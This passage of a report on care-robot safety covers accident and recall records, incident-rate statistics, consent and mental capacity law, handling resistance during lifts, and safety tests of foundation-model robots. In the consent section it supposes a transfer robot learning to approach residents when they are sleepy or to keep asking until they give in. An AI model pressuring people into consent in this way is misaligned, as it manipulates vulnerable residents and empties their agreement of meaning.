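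Stair-climbing lifts have caused worse harm. An attendant tilts the lift back and keeps it balanced while powered wheels carry a seated person up or down the stairs. Between February 2021 and February 2024, four accidents with lifts from one importer, Alba Japan, killed two people and seriously injured two. Investigators found that none of the lifts had a mechanism to stop it toppling forwards. In one model, the S35, a wheel that landed badly could also make the machine rear up. The investigators reported this after a death in 2022, and another S35 threw off its passenger for much the same reason in 2024.

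Blaming only the attendants would overlook a hazard that one maker knew about. Its manual explained that the lift pulls forwards if the attendant tilts it too far. The maker relied on a warning never to let go of the lift, which an attendant using a different model had done, although ISO 13482 treats warnings as the last resort. The ministry's entries don't mention any change to the lifts after these accidents.

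A recall can leave dangerous parts in place for years. In January 2025, a handrail bracket broke under someone going downstairs, more than 15 years after its maker began recalling it. By then the maker had dealt with only 57.6% of the brackets. A robot maker that can send a software repair to its whole fleet has an advantage when the fault is in the software.

### Sorting the causes

| Kind of cause | Recorded example | Harm |
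|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | Loose clutch screws in the wheelchair unit | An injured shoulder |
| Poor fit | Cuffs and straps pressing or rubbing on treadmill robots | At least 42 adverse events, mostly to the skin |
| Mistake in use, with no safeguard | A stair lift tilted too far forwards | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Programming error | Exoskeletons that lost balance during training | Falls, which an overhead tether caught |
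| Error of a learned component | No confirmed case | None on record |

Poor fit accounts for many of the milder injuries. Bessler and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of treadmill-type robots and found more than 169 adverse events among 985 participants, about 8% to 13% of whom were affected. More than half of the events involved the skin or the tissue beneath it. In one study of young patients, both obese children developed skin injuries, and two patients had skin lesions beside the edge of a diaper. A cuff that fits the average leg can therefore injure someone whose body or clothing differs slightly from what its designers expected.

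Many accidents fit more than one row. The Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, describes 27 accidents and near misses in its safety guide for care homes, *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021). In one, a transfer robot dragged a resident's buttocks across the bed because the carer had stopped the lift too early and hadn't checked for a gap between the resident and the mattress. The guide recommends better instruction. A sensor that blocked sideways movement until the resident was clear of the mattress would protect them even if the carer forgot to check.

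Japan's Association for Technical Aids, in *電動アシスト付きの歩行車が急減速し転倒しそうになる*, describes a power-assisted walker that braked so sharply on a sudden slope that its user nearly fell. Such walkers brake automatically downhill, and no part of this one was broken. The association suggests that the incident happened partly because the user didn't know the braking could be adjusted, the manual gave no warning about it, and the supplier had no rule for checking the slopes along the user's usual routes. A learned policy could also endanger its user while responding correctly to a slope.

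The programming errors are the closest to a mistake by a learned policy, and even these are hard to count. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* attributes three falls by two participants to such errors, and more than ten falls by a third to faulty crutches. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* appears to describe the same study, but links programming errors to only one of the three people. Investigators will find it even harder to agree about errors in a learned policy, because nobody wrote it line by line.

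None of these records contains a confirmed injury from on-site learning. This is weak evidence that such learning is safe, because few of the robots that touch people have learned on site. The records could also fail to identify such an injury. If every motor and sensor passed inspection afterwards, the maker could reasonably choose the code for an adverse event with no identified problem, which seven reports in MAUDE already have.

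### Who must report what

The duty to report depends largely on whether a robot is legally a medical device. In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA reminded ReWalk's maker of this duty when it cleared the device. Healthcare facilities must also report device-related deaths and serious injuries, as RecallCheck notes, but patients and their families don't have to. So when a robot is used in a private home instead of a nursing home, the maker may be the only party required to report injuries, and it may never hear about them.

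The EU also requires makers of medical devices to report serious incidents. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports. According to BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), they must search public databases, especially MAUDE, for harm from similar products and include the findings in these reports. Bessler and colleagues found no European equivalent of MAUDE operating in 2020, so a European maker may learn more about its competitors' accidents from American records than from European ones.

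Consumer robots fall under product safety law, which generally requires less reporting. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities when a product causes death or serious harm to health. US law focuses on defects that could create a substantial hazard. If a dressing robot sold for comfort slightly strains its owner's shoulder every week, but no strain is serious and no part is defective, the manufacturer may not have to report anything. A robot that a care home buys for its staff to operate may not count as a consumer product. Its manufacturer must still act if it believes the robot is dangerous, but that duty doesn't create a record of each injury.

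Japan divides its records by cause. Makers and importers must report serious product accidents, and the government publishes them. The Association for Technical Aids collects other accidents and near misses from care homes and families, in principle excluding those that the product caused. The association's report *福祉用具の安全な利用を推進するための調査研究事業 報告書* (2012) attributes about 60% of serious accidents to misuse, carelessness and poor fit rather than to the product. Robots that learn from their users would blur this division. If a robot learns to pull harder because its owner usually leans away, an injury from that pull is partly the product's fault and partly a matter of fit.

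Legal duties don't guarantee prompt reports. One Japanese manufacturer learned of a death on a stairlift the day it happened in July 2021, but the authorities didn't receive its report until June 2022. They gave the company a formal warning. In the United States, the FDA allowed the ReWalk exoskeleton onto the market in June 2014 and ordered its manufacturer to set up a registry of adverse events. According to FDAnews' *Communication Breakdown Lands Exoskeleton Company in Hot Water*, the manufacturer still hadn't corrected its plan 15 months later, and the FDA sent it a warning letter.

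Manufacturers seldom hear about less serious events. The Mitsubishi Research Institute's *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業 報告書* (2021) covers 639 Japanese care facilities that had bought robots, which it defines to include bed sensors. In the previous year, 4.5% of the facilities had an accident that needed medical attention and 13.9% had a near miss. Only 7.7% said they told manufacturers about near misses, and 84% had no manual for dealing with such events.

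About three in ten of the facilities had a committee on the safe use of robots and other technology. Of these, 24% reported a near miss, compared with 9% of the rest. This is probably because committees notice and write down events that other homes forget, although homes with more robots or more accidents may also be more likely to set one up. A regulator that ranked care homes by reported near misses could therefore punish the most careful ones.

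### Ten injuries, but over how many uses?

Suppose a maker learns of ten injuries from its lifting robot. What they mean depends on how often people used it:

| Transfers behind the ten injuries | Rate | For one person lifted six times a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About two injuries a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | One injury in 46 years |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | One injury in about 460 years |

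Even if the number of transfers is correct, ten injuries is a small count, and chance alone could produce it if the true average were anywhere from about 5 to 18. Missing reports could matter more. If the maker hears about only one injury in ten, the robot in the last row actually injures someone once in 100,000 transfers.

MAUDE has no such denominator. It received one exoskeleton report in 2023 and six in each of the next two years. The increase may mean that exoskeletons became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that users became more willing to report. BEUDAMED's tool for manufacturers displays a 500% rise between two successive two-year periods, but the count rose only from 2 to 12.

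Counting per user is better but doesn't show how much each person used the device. Lifeward, ReWalk's current maker, puts fractures at under 4% of users in its *ReWalk Important Safety Information*. That figure counts a person who walks for two hours a month the same as one who walks every day. BriefGlance's *Lifeward's ReWalk Exoskeleton Shows Zero Fractures in German Users Since 2018* reports more recent company figures, with no fractures among 97 German users and a drop in the worldwide figure from 3% to 0.3% between 2020 and 2025. If the true risk were still 3%, a group of 97 would have no fractures only about 5% of the time, so the German result suggests an improvement. It can't confirm the 0.3%, because a group that size would also have no fractures 38% of the time if the risk were 1%.

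Clinics can count sessions more easily than a manufacturer can count walks at home. *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* found one device-related adverse event among 33 patients, a man whose blood pressure dropped after three sessions in a row. The estimated rate was 0.63% per session (95% confidence interval −0.56% to 1.81%). A rate cannot be negative, so the interval mainly shows how little anyone can infer from one affected patient.

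The reported rate of adverse events also depends on how carefully researchers record complaints. In the studies that Bessler and colleagues reviewed, a treadmill robot called LokoHelp had 259 adverse events per 100 users, and the Gait Trainer had 3. Yet where severity was known, LokoHelp's events were the mildest of any robot's, and most were discomfort from the harness. The team that used it probably recorded complaints that other teams ignored. Trials also disagree on which events are serious. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability of the ABLE lower-limb exoskeleton* notes that some earlier trials didn't class fractures as serious adverse events.

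### The injuries of ordinary care

Device databases also leave out injuries from manual care, the alternative to using a robot. If a carer drops a resident while lifting them by hand, no product was involved, so no manufacturer files a report. The fall may appear only in the care home's own records. If the carer injures their back, that injury is reported to a workplace safety agency instead.

Injuries from handling patients are common among hospital staff. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration reported 6.8 work-related injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time hospital employees for 2011. Overexertion and awkward movements, often while handling patients, caused nearly half of the cases in which staff missed work. The figure is old and includes injuries unrelated to lifting. It is also a yearly rate per employee, so it isn't directly comparable to a robot's injuries per transfer.

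For patients, the veterans' trial offers a better comparison because it counted harm in both groups. About 15% of those with an exoskeleton and about 17% of those without one had at least one serious adverse event. Nine of the 11 fractures in the trial were unrelated to the exoskeleton. But the veterans walked so little in the device that the similar rates don't show that heavy use is safe.

Conventional lifts can also cause harm. The Japanese ministry's list includes three falls during transfers with care lifts between December 2022 and June 2024. A person in their nineties died in the first, and a strap came off in the second. The risks of a robot that replaces such a lift should be compared with the risk of these falls, as well as with the risks of lifting by hand.

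A fair comparison would count injuries to patients and injuries to staff per 100,000 transfers, separately for lifting by hand, with a conventional lift and with a robot. A care home with 50 residents who each need six transfers a day makes about 110,000 transfers a year. If, hypothetically, lifting by hand injured four residents and six carers in that time, and a robot injured five residents and one carer, the robot would reduce total injuries from ten to six but injure one more resident. A combined injury rate would hide this shift in risk from carers to residents. The shift matters because 21 of the 23 manufacturers in the Mitsubishi survey gave reducing the burden on staff as a purpose of their robot, while only five mentioned helping users become more independent.

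### What a report on a learning robot should contain

A report that says "dressing robot injured shoulder, no fault found" is of little use to anyone. For a robot that learns, a useful report might look like this (the entries are an illustration):

| Item | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fleet policy 4.2, with a saved copy of this robot's own tuning, memories and instructions | Which other robots would behave the same way |
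| Recent changes | Fleet update nine days earlier; pulling speed retuned on six nights since | Whether the injury followed a change |
| Movement | Planned and actual positions of both arms for the last two minutes | Whether the policy chose badly or the motors failed to follow it |
| Contact force | Peak of 17 newtons at the wrist, with a limit of 18 | Whether the force limit failed or was too high for this person |
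| Monitor and stops | No alarm, no stop, all sensors connected | Whether the safety functions worked |
| Person | Stroke two months earlier; shoulder last measured before it | Whether the user still matched the safety case |
| Carer | In the room, but had not been told of the update | Whether training or instructions contributed |
| Use | 18 dressings since the last change, 40,000 across the fleet on version 4.2 | The denominator |
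| Follow-up | Pain on the second day, scan on the fourth | Harm that appears late |

In this example, the force limit worked but was too high for a shoulder that had stiffened since anyone last measured it. A peak of 30 newtons would have indicated a failed safety function. Without the force record, an investigator couldn't tell these two cases apart and might recommend a new sensor when the person needed a lower limit.

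Saving a copy of what a robot has learned matters most when the robot keeps learning. The Lokomat patient reported pain at the start of a session, after the damage had probably begun. If a robot retunes itself every night, the version that hurt someone could be gone before they complain. Robots should therefore keep dated copies for at least several weeks and let a carer preserve them by pressing a button. The EU's rule on keeping safety data for a year may not cover the learned policy a robot uses to pull a sleeve onto someone's arm.

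Carers can't be expected to collect most of this by hand. The robot should store the technical entries automatically and count its own uses. Regulators need that count to calculate incident rates, and MAUDE doesn't include it. A person would still have to record the resident's condition and any pain or bruising in the following days, since a robot that missed the signs of injury during dressing will probably not detect them later.

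## Vulnerability and consent

Risk assessments for workplace robots rely on people to help keep themselves safe. Thomessen (2024), in *How to Manage the Safety of Service Robots*, lists the usual safeguards in order: site rules, such as wearing protective clothing; safety functions that designers build into the robot; and training that the employer gives users. Designers may ignore dangers from unreasonable behaviour, such as crawling on the floor. In a nursing home, only the safety functions remain. Residents don't wear protective clothing, people with dementia may not remember training, and none of the residents' behaviour counts as unreasonable. Thomessen concludes that a robot certified for a shop or restaurant isn't safe enough for a nursing home.

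Thomessen works for a robot company, and his paper is an argument without trial data. He also goes too far in ruling out training altogether. Some people with dementia have learned to use a robot at home, though an assessor can't assume that others will.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Vulnerable" can mean several things, and each changes a different part of the assessment:

- A body that injures easily makes the harm more severe. A robot that comes round a corner and startles a resident may never touch her, but if she falls, brittle bones can turn a stumble into a broken hip.
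- A limited ability to notice or escape danger makes harm harder to avoid. In one of Thomessen's cases, a resident is leaning on the robot when it starts to move, and she may be too unsteady to catch herself.
- Dependence on the helper keeps exposure high. A restaurant can switch off a faulty robot and let customers fetch their own plates. A resident who can't reach the toilet without the robot will probably go on using it, faults included.
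- Difficulty refusing removes a safeguard that assessors may take for granted. If a sleeve hurts, most people complain and the carer stops. Someone who can't find the words may put up with the same pain every morning.

Thomessen covers the first two in detail but doesn't discuss refusal. He considers a resident with dementia who attacks the robot, and wants the robot to be able to protect itself. But nurses and researchers also treat hitting as a sign that someone is resisting care. A resident who hits a robot may be refusing its help in the only way she still can. A designer who plans only for damage to the robot will miss that refusal.

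Physical and cognitive vulnerability don't always occur together. A man paralysed from the neck down can't dodge a fork held by a robot, but he can refuse it aloud, so he needs a reliable voice command for stopping the robot. A woman with early dementia who can easily walk away from the robot may still agree to anything suggested in a confident voice, so she needs someone to check that she really agrees.

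### Capacity in English law

Touching someone without consent can be battery, a civil wrong. According to the UK government's notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, consent is a complete defence to that claim. The law presumes that adults have the capacity to consent. Under *Persons who lack capacity*, the first part of the Act, someone can't make a decision if they are unable to do any one of the following:

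- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision.

The cause must also be an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

The test of mental capacity is meant to be generous. Simple language or pictures may be enough to help a person understand the information, and the person needs to remember it only long enough to decide. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* accept blinking an eye as communication.

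The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice. Before a robot lifts a woman, she would need to understand that a machine will carry her, that it could hurt or drop her, and that she may have to stay in bed or wait for a carer if she refuses. If the robot learns on site, it is also foreseeable that it will lift her differently next month.

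Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that a person may lack the mental capacity to make some decisions but not others, and that the loss can be temporary. A woman who wakes up confused at seven may be able to decide about the robot at eleven. She may understand that the robot will lift her but not a request to let the manufacturer keep the video.

When someone lacks capacity, others must decide in that person's best interests, taking account of the person's past and present wishes. A person can appoint an attorney in advance to make such decisions. The carer often makes the decisions about everyday care. The Act protects a carer who touches someone without consent, provided the carer reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity and that touching them is in their best interests. With a robot, the belief that matters is presumably that of the carer who starts it.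 If the robot changed how it lifts overnight and nobody told the carer, the carer may be judging a movement the robot no longer makes.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK has ratified, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the convention wants supported decision-making to replace decisions that others make in a person's best interests. If nobody can establish what a person wants, supporters should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences.

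Suppose a resident has always hated being handled by strangers and now resists the robot, although it would get her to breakfast on time. A carer judging her best interests might give more weight to breakfast. A supporter following her preferences would look for another way to help her up, or bring breakfast to her bed. English law also requires support, but still allows a best-interests decision like the carer's. The convention's approach is more respectful of her, but gives less guidance when a resident's preferences are unclear.

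A robot could provide some of the support. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* suggests that a robot might demonstrate movements or show them on a screen. A lifting robot could likewise show a short film of the transfer before anyone asks the person to agree to it.

### Assent and dissent

Research ethics has practical rules for people who can't consent. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* defines assent as affirmative agreement by someone who understands at least something about taking part. Assent alone isn't enough to enrol a person who can't consent, so a surrogate must also consent. Researchers can also give the person an opportunity to dissent.

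Under a Japanese guideline described in *Ethics Guideline Development for Neuroscience Research involving Patients with Mental Illness*, consent to research requires more capacity than consent to care, because a participant may not benefit. Researchers should also confirm the person's intentions each time. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a study on a specialist dementia ward, an assistant looked for assent or dissent in patients' words, faces and body language. Under the protocol in *An integrated intervention of computerized cognitive training and physical exercise*, for people with Alzheimer's disease, signs of dissent count as withdrawn consent and the session ends.

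English law has a similar rule for research with people who lack capacity. Researchers must not continue with anything the person appears to object to, unless it protects them from harm, pain or discomfort. If someone objected after a robot had lifted them, that exception would have to cover holding them safely and putting them down.

Most of this practice comes from activities that people can stop whenever they want. In the home trial by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, a 98-year-old man who lived alone completed none of the robot's mental exercises. Whatever his reason, he could ignore the robot, which a person being lifted by a robot can't do. All nine participants also had enough capacity to give informed consent.

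Researchers know much less about people with severe dementia. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants who had dementia. Only 14 of the studies reported its severity, and just 22 of the 164 people whose severity was known had severe dementia.

### What people want from care robots

Interviews and workshops reveal how people feel about robot care, but few of those questioned would be the ones receiving it.

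| Study | Participants | Who they were | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Schmiedel | 23, in one Swiss nursing home | 5 residents, 8 carers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives, 2 bystanders | A planned robot that guides residents to therapy |
| Harmsen and colleagues | 57, in the Netherlands | 4 people with dementia, 7 with intellectual disabilities, 14 family carers, 32 professionals | A robot that recognises emotions |
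| Boudouraki and colleagues | 8, in the UK | 4 older members of the public, 4 professionals with care home experience | Several robots and wearable sensors |

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), Zhong and Schmiedel asked what a robot should do if a resident refused to go to therapy. Everyone agreed that it should eventually accept the refusal. The carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted it to try persuasion first, but the residents did not ask for this. One therapist said staff always try at least twice.

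The groups also disagreed about letting residents walk back from therapy alone. Some residents wanted that choice, while carers worried about falls and having to search for people who got lost. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should let the resident go and tell the staff. This is a sensible compromise for walking, because a carer has time to catch up, but it wouldn't work for a resident who wants to climb out of a lifting robot's arms.

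Participants in Harmsen and colleagues' study, *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (2026), liked the idea of a robot that offers reminders and company but strongly opposed robots that feed or bathe people. "I don't want a robot touching me," said one person with dementia, who already had carers they liked. Professionals also worried that a resident might choke while a robot fed them. A family carer saw the choice differently, saying "it's a robot or nothing." None of the four people with dementia had used a robot, so their opinions were not based on experience.

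Some members of the public interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* thought that a robot might be less stressful than a person for washing or changing diapers, but stressed that the older person should decide. Others would accept a robot only for patients who were unconscious or had no family or friends, although unconscious patients can't decide for themselves.

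*Automating the Home*, a 2025 report from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, reaches similar conclusions from a review of rules and standards. It concerns robots that help mainly through conversation and reminders. Its nine recommendations, listed in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, include a dedicated regulator and ethical guidelines to ensure that users understand what a robot can do, how it uses their data and when a person must oversee it. Helen Meese, the report's author, argues that human dignity must be at the forefront of regulation, according to Flaig's *Robots are nearly ready to provide home care*. The report offers expert opinion and does not measure what users want, and its recommendations would need more detail to cover a robot that lifts people.

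### Does consent survive learning?

The argument that on-site learning weakens consent has four premises:

1. A person's agreement covers the care she understood when she agreed to it.
2. What she understood was how the robot behaved at that time.
3. On-site learning changes how the robot behaves.
4. Nobody asks her again.

It follows that her agreement may no longer cover what the robot does.

The first premise is close to the legal test, and the third is true by definition. The fourth depends on how the care home uses the robot. The second is the weakest, because people often agree to a purpose, such as getting out of bed, without caring about the exact path of the robot's arms. Her agreement surely still holds if the robot learns to place its hand a centimetre lower on her back, but probably not if it learns to put an arm between her thighs to steady the lift. The argument therefore succeeds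 only for changes that would matter to her, such as a change in where the robot touches her, how hard it pulls or how much risk it takes.

A robot could also learn to influence whether a resident agrees to a transfer. Carers and therapists in the Swiss study wanted the robot to tailor its persuasion to each resident and adjust it to their reactions. If completed transfers count as success, such a robot might learn to ask when a resident is sleepy, or to keep asking until she gives in, which could make her consent less meaningful even if the robot's movements stayed the same.

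One option is to ask the person receiving care to consent to a range of behaviour. A carer could let her feel the slowest and fastest lifts, and agree with her that the robot won't touch certain places. The robot could then learn within those limits without asking her every day. This works well for someone who can understand and weigh the whole range. But she may accept a narrower range than engineers have tested for safety, because a lift at the fastest safe speed can still frighten her.

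Consent could also be renewed after each update. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) recommends dynamic consent, which lets people make more detailed choices over time instead of signing once. This could work for a few major updates a year, but if the robot retunes itself every night, the person would face 365 requests, and most people would soon say yes without listening. A short question before each lift and a fuller explanation when something important changes would be more manageable. The person must also have a real option to refuse. If the manufacturer no longer supports the old version, refusing the update could mean losing the robot's help.

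Renewing consent is harder when dementia progresses. A woman may have the capacity to consent when she first accepts the robot but lack it by the third update. Her earlier consent is good evidence of what she wanted, but someone else must now judge whether she would have accepted the update.

Defenders of learning can also point out that human carers get tired, pick up habits and leave their jobs, and nobody asks residents to sign a new consent form. This shows that consent to care can't require the same movement every time. But a resident can usually see that a new carer has arrived, whereas an updated robot looks the same. A carer can also understand "not like that" and stop. People can therefore accept a changing helper more safely if it reliably responds to refusal, so detecting dissent is as important as getting the original consent.

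### Recordings, visitors and staff

A person can accept a robot's help without agreeing to every use of its recordings. A woman might let the robot use force readings to adjust how it lifts her, but refuse to let the manufacturer train other robots on video of her being washed. The care home should ask about these uses separately, and the robot should still lift her if she refuses to share data.

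If a person withdraws consent, the camera can be stopped and the maker can delete the video, but the trained policy may keep what it learned from that video. The person should know this before they agree.

Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study about filming in a bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff wanted to respect an older person's request to stop filming, while carers considered observation part of their duty. The developers responded with software that analyses joint movements without storing the camera images. A lifting robot could do much the same, since its movements depend more on force and body position than on a recognisable face.

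Relatives and visitors may appear in recordings without their consent. All the relatives in the Swiss study disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family, even to help it make conversation with the resident. A visitor can leave the room if a sign warns that the robot is recording, but a daughter shouldn't have to choose between her privacy and seeing her mother. The robot should be able to stop collecting training data during a visit, and staff should tell visitors if a remote operator can see into the room.

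Staff have less freedom to leave. In *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (2025), Boudouraki and colleagues report that professionals firmly rejected sharing data from their own bodies, such as signs of stress. They feared that managers would use the data to cut costs or that it could put their jobs at risk. A carer who shows a robot how to lift someone could have the same worry about the recording. A carer's agreement to an employer's request is weak evidence of consent if refusing could harm their job, so the recordings should have a narrow purpose and managers shouldn't use them to rank staff.

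These limits conflict with accident investigation, which needs a record of what the robot did. A robot could keep a short, locked record for safety and hold training data separately. A carer could then turn off the collection of training data without losing evidence of an injury.

### When someone pulls away during a lift

A woman with dementia agrees to move from her bed to a wheelchair. The robot lifts her, and halfway there she cries out and pulls her arm away. (The case is an illustration.)

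The robot first has to detect that something is wrong. In *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, Lagerlund, Thunborg and Sandborgh (2022) used a scale of 13 signs of resistance to care, including pulling or pushing away, grabbing an object or a person, hitting, saying no, crying and clenching the mouth. Force sensors could detect some of these signs, and a microphone or camera could detect others.

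Physical signs of refusal can be hard to interpret. Lagerlund and colleagues filmed 23 transfers of two women with Alzheimer's disease. One, aged 83, had a condition that made her muscles stiffen involuntarily when someone moved her. Her carers reported that she tensed her whole body, cried out and seemed to struggle when they turned her to fit a lifting sling. Yet before the researchers changed her care, she scored zero for both resistance and pain. The other, aged 78, sometimes walked away from the toilet or held on to its handles, although she had the strength and balance to sit down. The researchers suspected that she didn't understand what the carers wanted.

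A robot is unlikely to distinguish pain, fear, stiffness, confusion and refusal more reliably than trained people can. Fortunately, its first response can be the same for all of them:

| Stage | What the robot does | What the carer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lift | Shows the movement and waits for agreement | Explains it and checks that she understands |
| She pulls away | Stops carrying her onwards, keeps her supported, avoids tightening its hold and calls for help | Comes at once and talks to her face to face |
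| Getting her down | Lowers her slowly onto the nearest safe surface | Tells her what is happening and steadies her if needed |
| Afterwards | Waits for a carer before trying again | Checks for pain and asks what she wants now |

If a woman resists while a robot is lifting her from her bed to a wheelchair, the robot cannot safely freeze or let go. It may have to finish the movement if the wheelchair is the nearest safe surface. The carer should then offer to take her back to bed as soon as it is safe.

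A robot that holds a woman while she pulls away is restraining her. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, restraint includes using force against someone who is resisting and restricting their movement in any way. The person using restraint must reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The robot may therefore support her until she is safely down, but may not carry her on to the dining room just to get her to breakfast on time. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* advises staff in an emergency to restrain a person as briefly and as little as possible, until they can assess the person's capacity.

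The robot should respond to possible objections, but a false alarm interrupts a lift that the person wants and could leave them waiting for a carer. As an illustration, suppose the robot makes six transfers a day and the person objects during one in 20. If it detects 95% of these objections and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other transfers, it will raise a false alarm about every three and a half days and miss a real objection about every 67 days. A more sensitive robot would miss fewer objections but raise more false alarms. Brief interruptions seem better than carrying a frightened person against their will, but staff would need to respond quickly.

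If a patient resists a transfer and the robot records only that the transfer failed, it may learn to hold her more firmly next time. A carer should mark the episode as a possible refusal, and the robot shouldn't use it for training until someone has reviewed it. Lying still shouldn't automatically count as agreement, since she may be too frightened to move.

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled on consent by people whose care restricts their freedom. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reports that, under the ruling, someone without legal capacity may still validly consent to confinement if they have a basic understanding of their situation and show that they accept it, but nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Disability charities reacted with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment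 prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*. Not inferring consent in cases of serious doubt would be a sensible rule for robots too, although the ruling doesn't decide when a robot may lift someone.

The next attempt may go better if the carer changes the approach. Eye contact, touch and clear instructions seemed to calm the 83-year-old woman, while speed made her stiffer. She showed less discomfort after her carers adapted. The 78-year-old woman, who often forgot her glasses, seemed to follow instructions better when the carer stood on her right, but her results varied too much to show a clear improvement. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but the carers found causes that a robot measuring only force would have missed.

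### Consent and safety can't replace each other

A signed consent form doesn't make a robot safe. According to the notes on the Mental Capacity Act, consent is no defence to negligence. A care home that uses a lift it knows is faulty is still responsible, even if the resident agreed to its use.

Consent also depends on evidence about safety. Nobody can properly weigh the risk of a broken hip if the manufacturer doesn't know how often the robot causes one. Dependence makes the problem worse, because someone who believes the only alternative to a robot is no help may accept almost any risk. A resident also can't consent for a carer whose hand is between her and the robot, or for a visitor the robot might run into.

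Safety rules can also restrict people too much. English law doesn't treat people as lacking capacity merely because they make an unwise decision. A man who understands that he might choke may still prefer ordinary food to purée. If his feeding robot is designed never to serve it, the manufacturer has made that decision for him. The professionals in the UK workshop said that carers are trained to decide case by case whether a resident's health or freedom should come first at meals, which a fixed software rule can't do.

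Some measures that protect the robot or its user may also make it harder for the user to refuse. Professionals in the Dutch study worried that agitated residents would press buttons impulsively, and some wanted the emergency shutdown hidden or available only to staff. That might prevent a dangerous stop, but a frightened resident would be unable to stop the robot herself. A better design would give her a large button that always makes the robot pause or lower her safely, and reserve only the full power-off for staff.

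A force limit that protects an eye should apply whatever the user says, because exceeding it serves no reasonable purpose. Rules that trade a person's independence for their own safety need more flexibility. Thomessen describes such a trade-off, in which a robot may have to move quickly and close to people to be useful, but some risk remains. He proposes insurance to pay for care after an accident. Insurance would help an injured resident, but she or someone who knows her wishes should have a say beforehand in how much of that risk to accept.

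## Tests of robots run by foundation models

Most robots that have fed or supported patients do one job, which their engineers could describe in advance. A foundation model's broad training lets a robot attempt almost anything a person asks for. The same robot might bring tea and later help someone put on a cardigan. This is attractive in a home with too few carers, but most safety evidence depends on the robot having a fixed task.

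### From a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind released one, Gemini Robotics 2, on 30 July 2026. It can control a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips", according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Models of this type generally work in a loop:

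1. Cameras photograph the scene. Software turns the pictures, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into numbers.
2. A large neural network processes the numbers. Its developers trained it on images and text, which is how it connects the words "watering can" with the look of one, and then on recordings of robots at work.
3. The network outputs a short run of movements, often covering a second or less.
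4. The robot carries out some or all of the run, takes new pictures and starts again.

An engineer who wants to know why the arm swung left has no line of code to look up.

For longer jobs, a second model does the planning. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that talks to people, divides a request into steps, sends each step to the action model and uses video to check whether the step worked. In Parada's example, someone asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

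The planner and the action model can fail separately. The planner may decide to give a hot drink to someone who can't hold it, and the action model may then deliver the drink without error. Or the planner may choose a harmless step, such as moving a pillow, and the action model may snag the person's ear while moving it.

### Why a list of hazards runs out

The analysts of the dressing robot could work from a flow chart of its one task. A robot that takes open instructions has no such chart. Suppose it understands 50 verbs, 200 objects and 100 places. That makes a million possible instructions, many of them silly. A laboratory that spent one minute on each would need nearly two years of testing day and night, and would have tried each one only once, with one person in one posture. (The numbers are an illustration.)

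The same instruction can also produce different movements when the wording, the furniture or the light changes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of tests for vision-language-action models, therefore varies all three. It sorts hazards into 13 categories, covering physical contact, instructions and perception. It assesses the whole movement, which is better than checking only the result because a robot could drag a mug across a sleeping man's face and still complete its task by putting the mug on the table.

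Engineers can still list the injuries a robot could cause. It can burn, crush, cut, choke or strain someone, or make them fall, and that list stays fairly short however many instructions the robot accepts. Working backwards from each injury to a limit that would prevent it is probably the only form of hazard analysis that remains practical for such robots.

### Testing whether a model recognises danger

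Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can assess physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based on 2023 injury reports from US emergency departments and typical limits on what a robot can handle. AI models turned this material into short written scenes, images and videos, and people supplied the correct answers. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must name the most likely injury, rate its severity and predict what would happen if the robot told the grandmother.

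| Material | What the model had to do | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenes | Name the likeliest injury | 92.3% correct, average of the three leading models |
| The same scenes | Judge whether the risk was severe | 88.7% correct, same average |
| The same scenes | Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| The same scenes | Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
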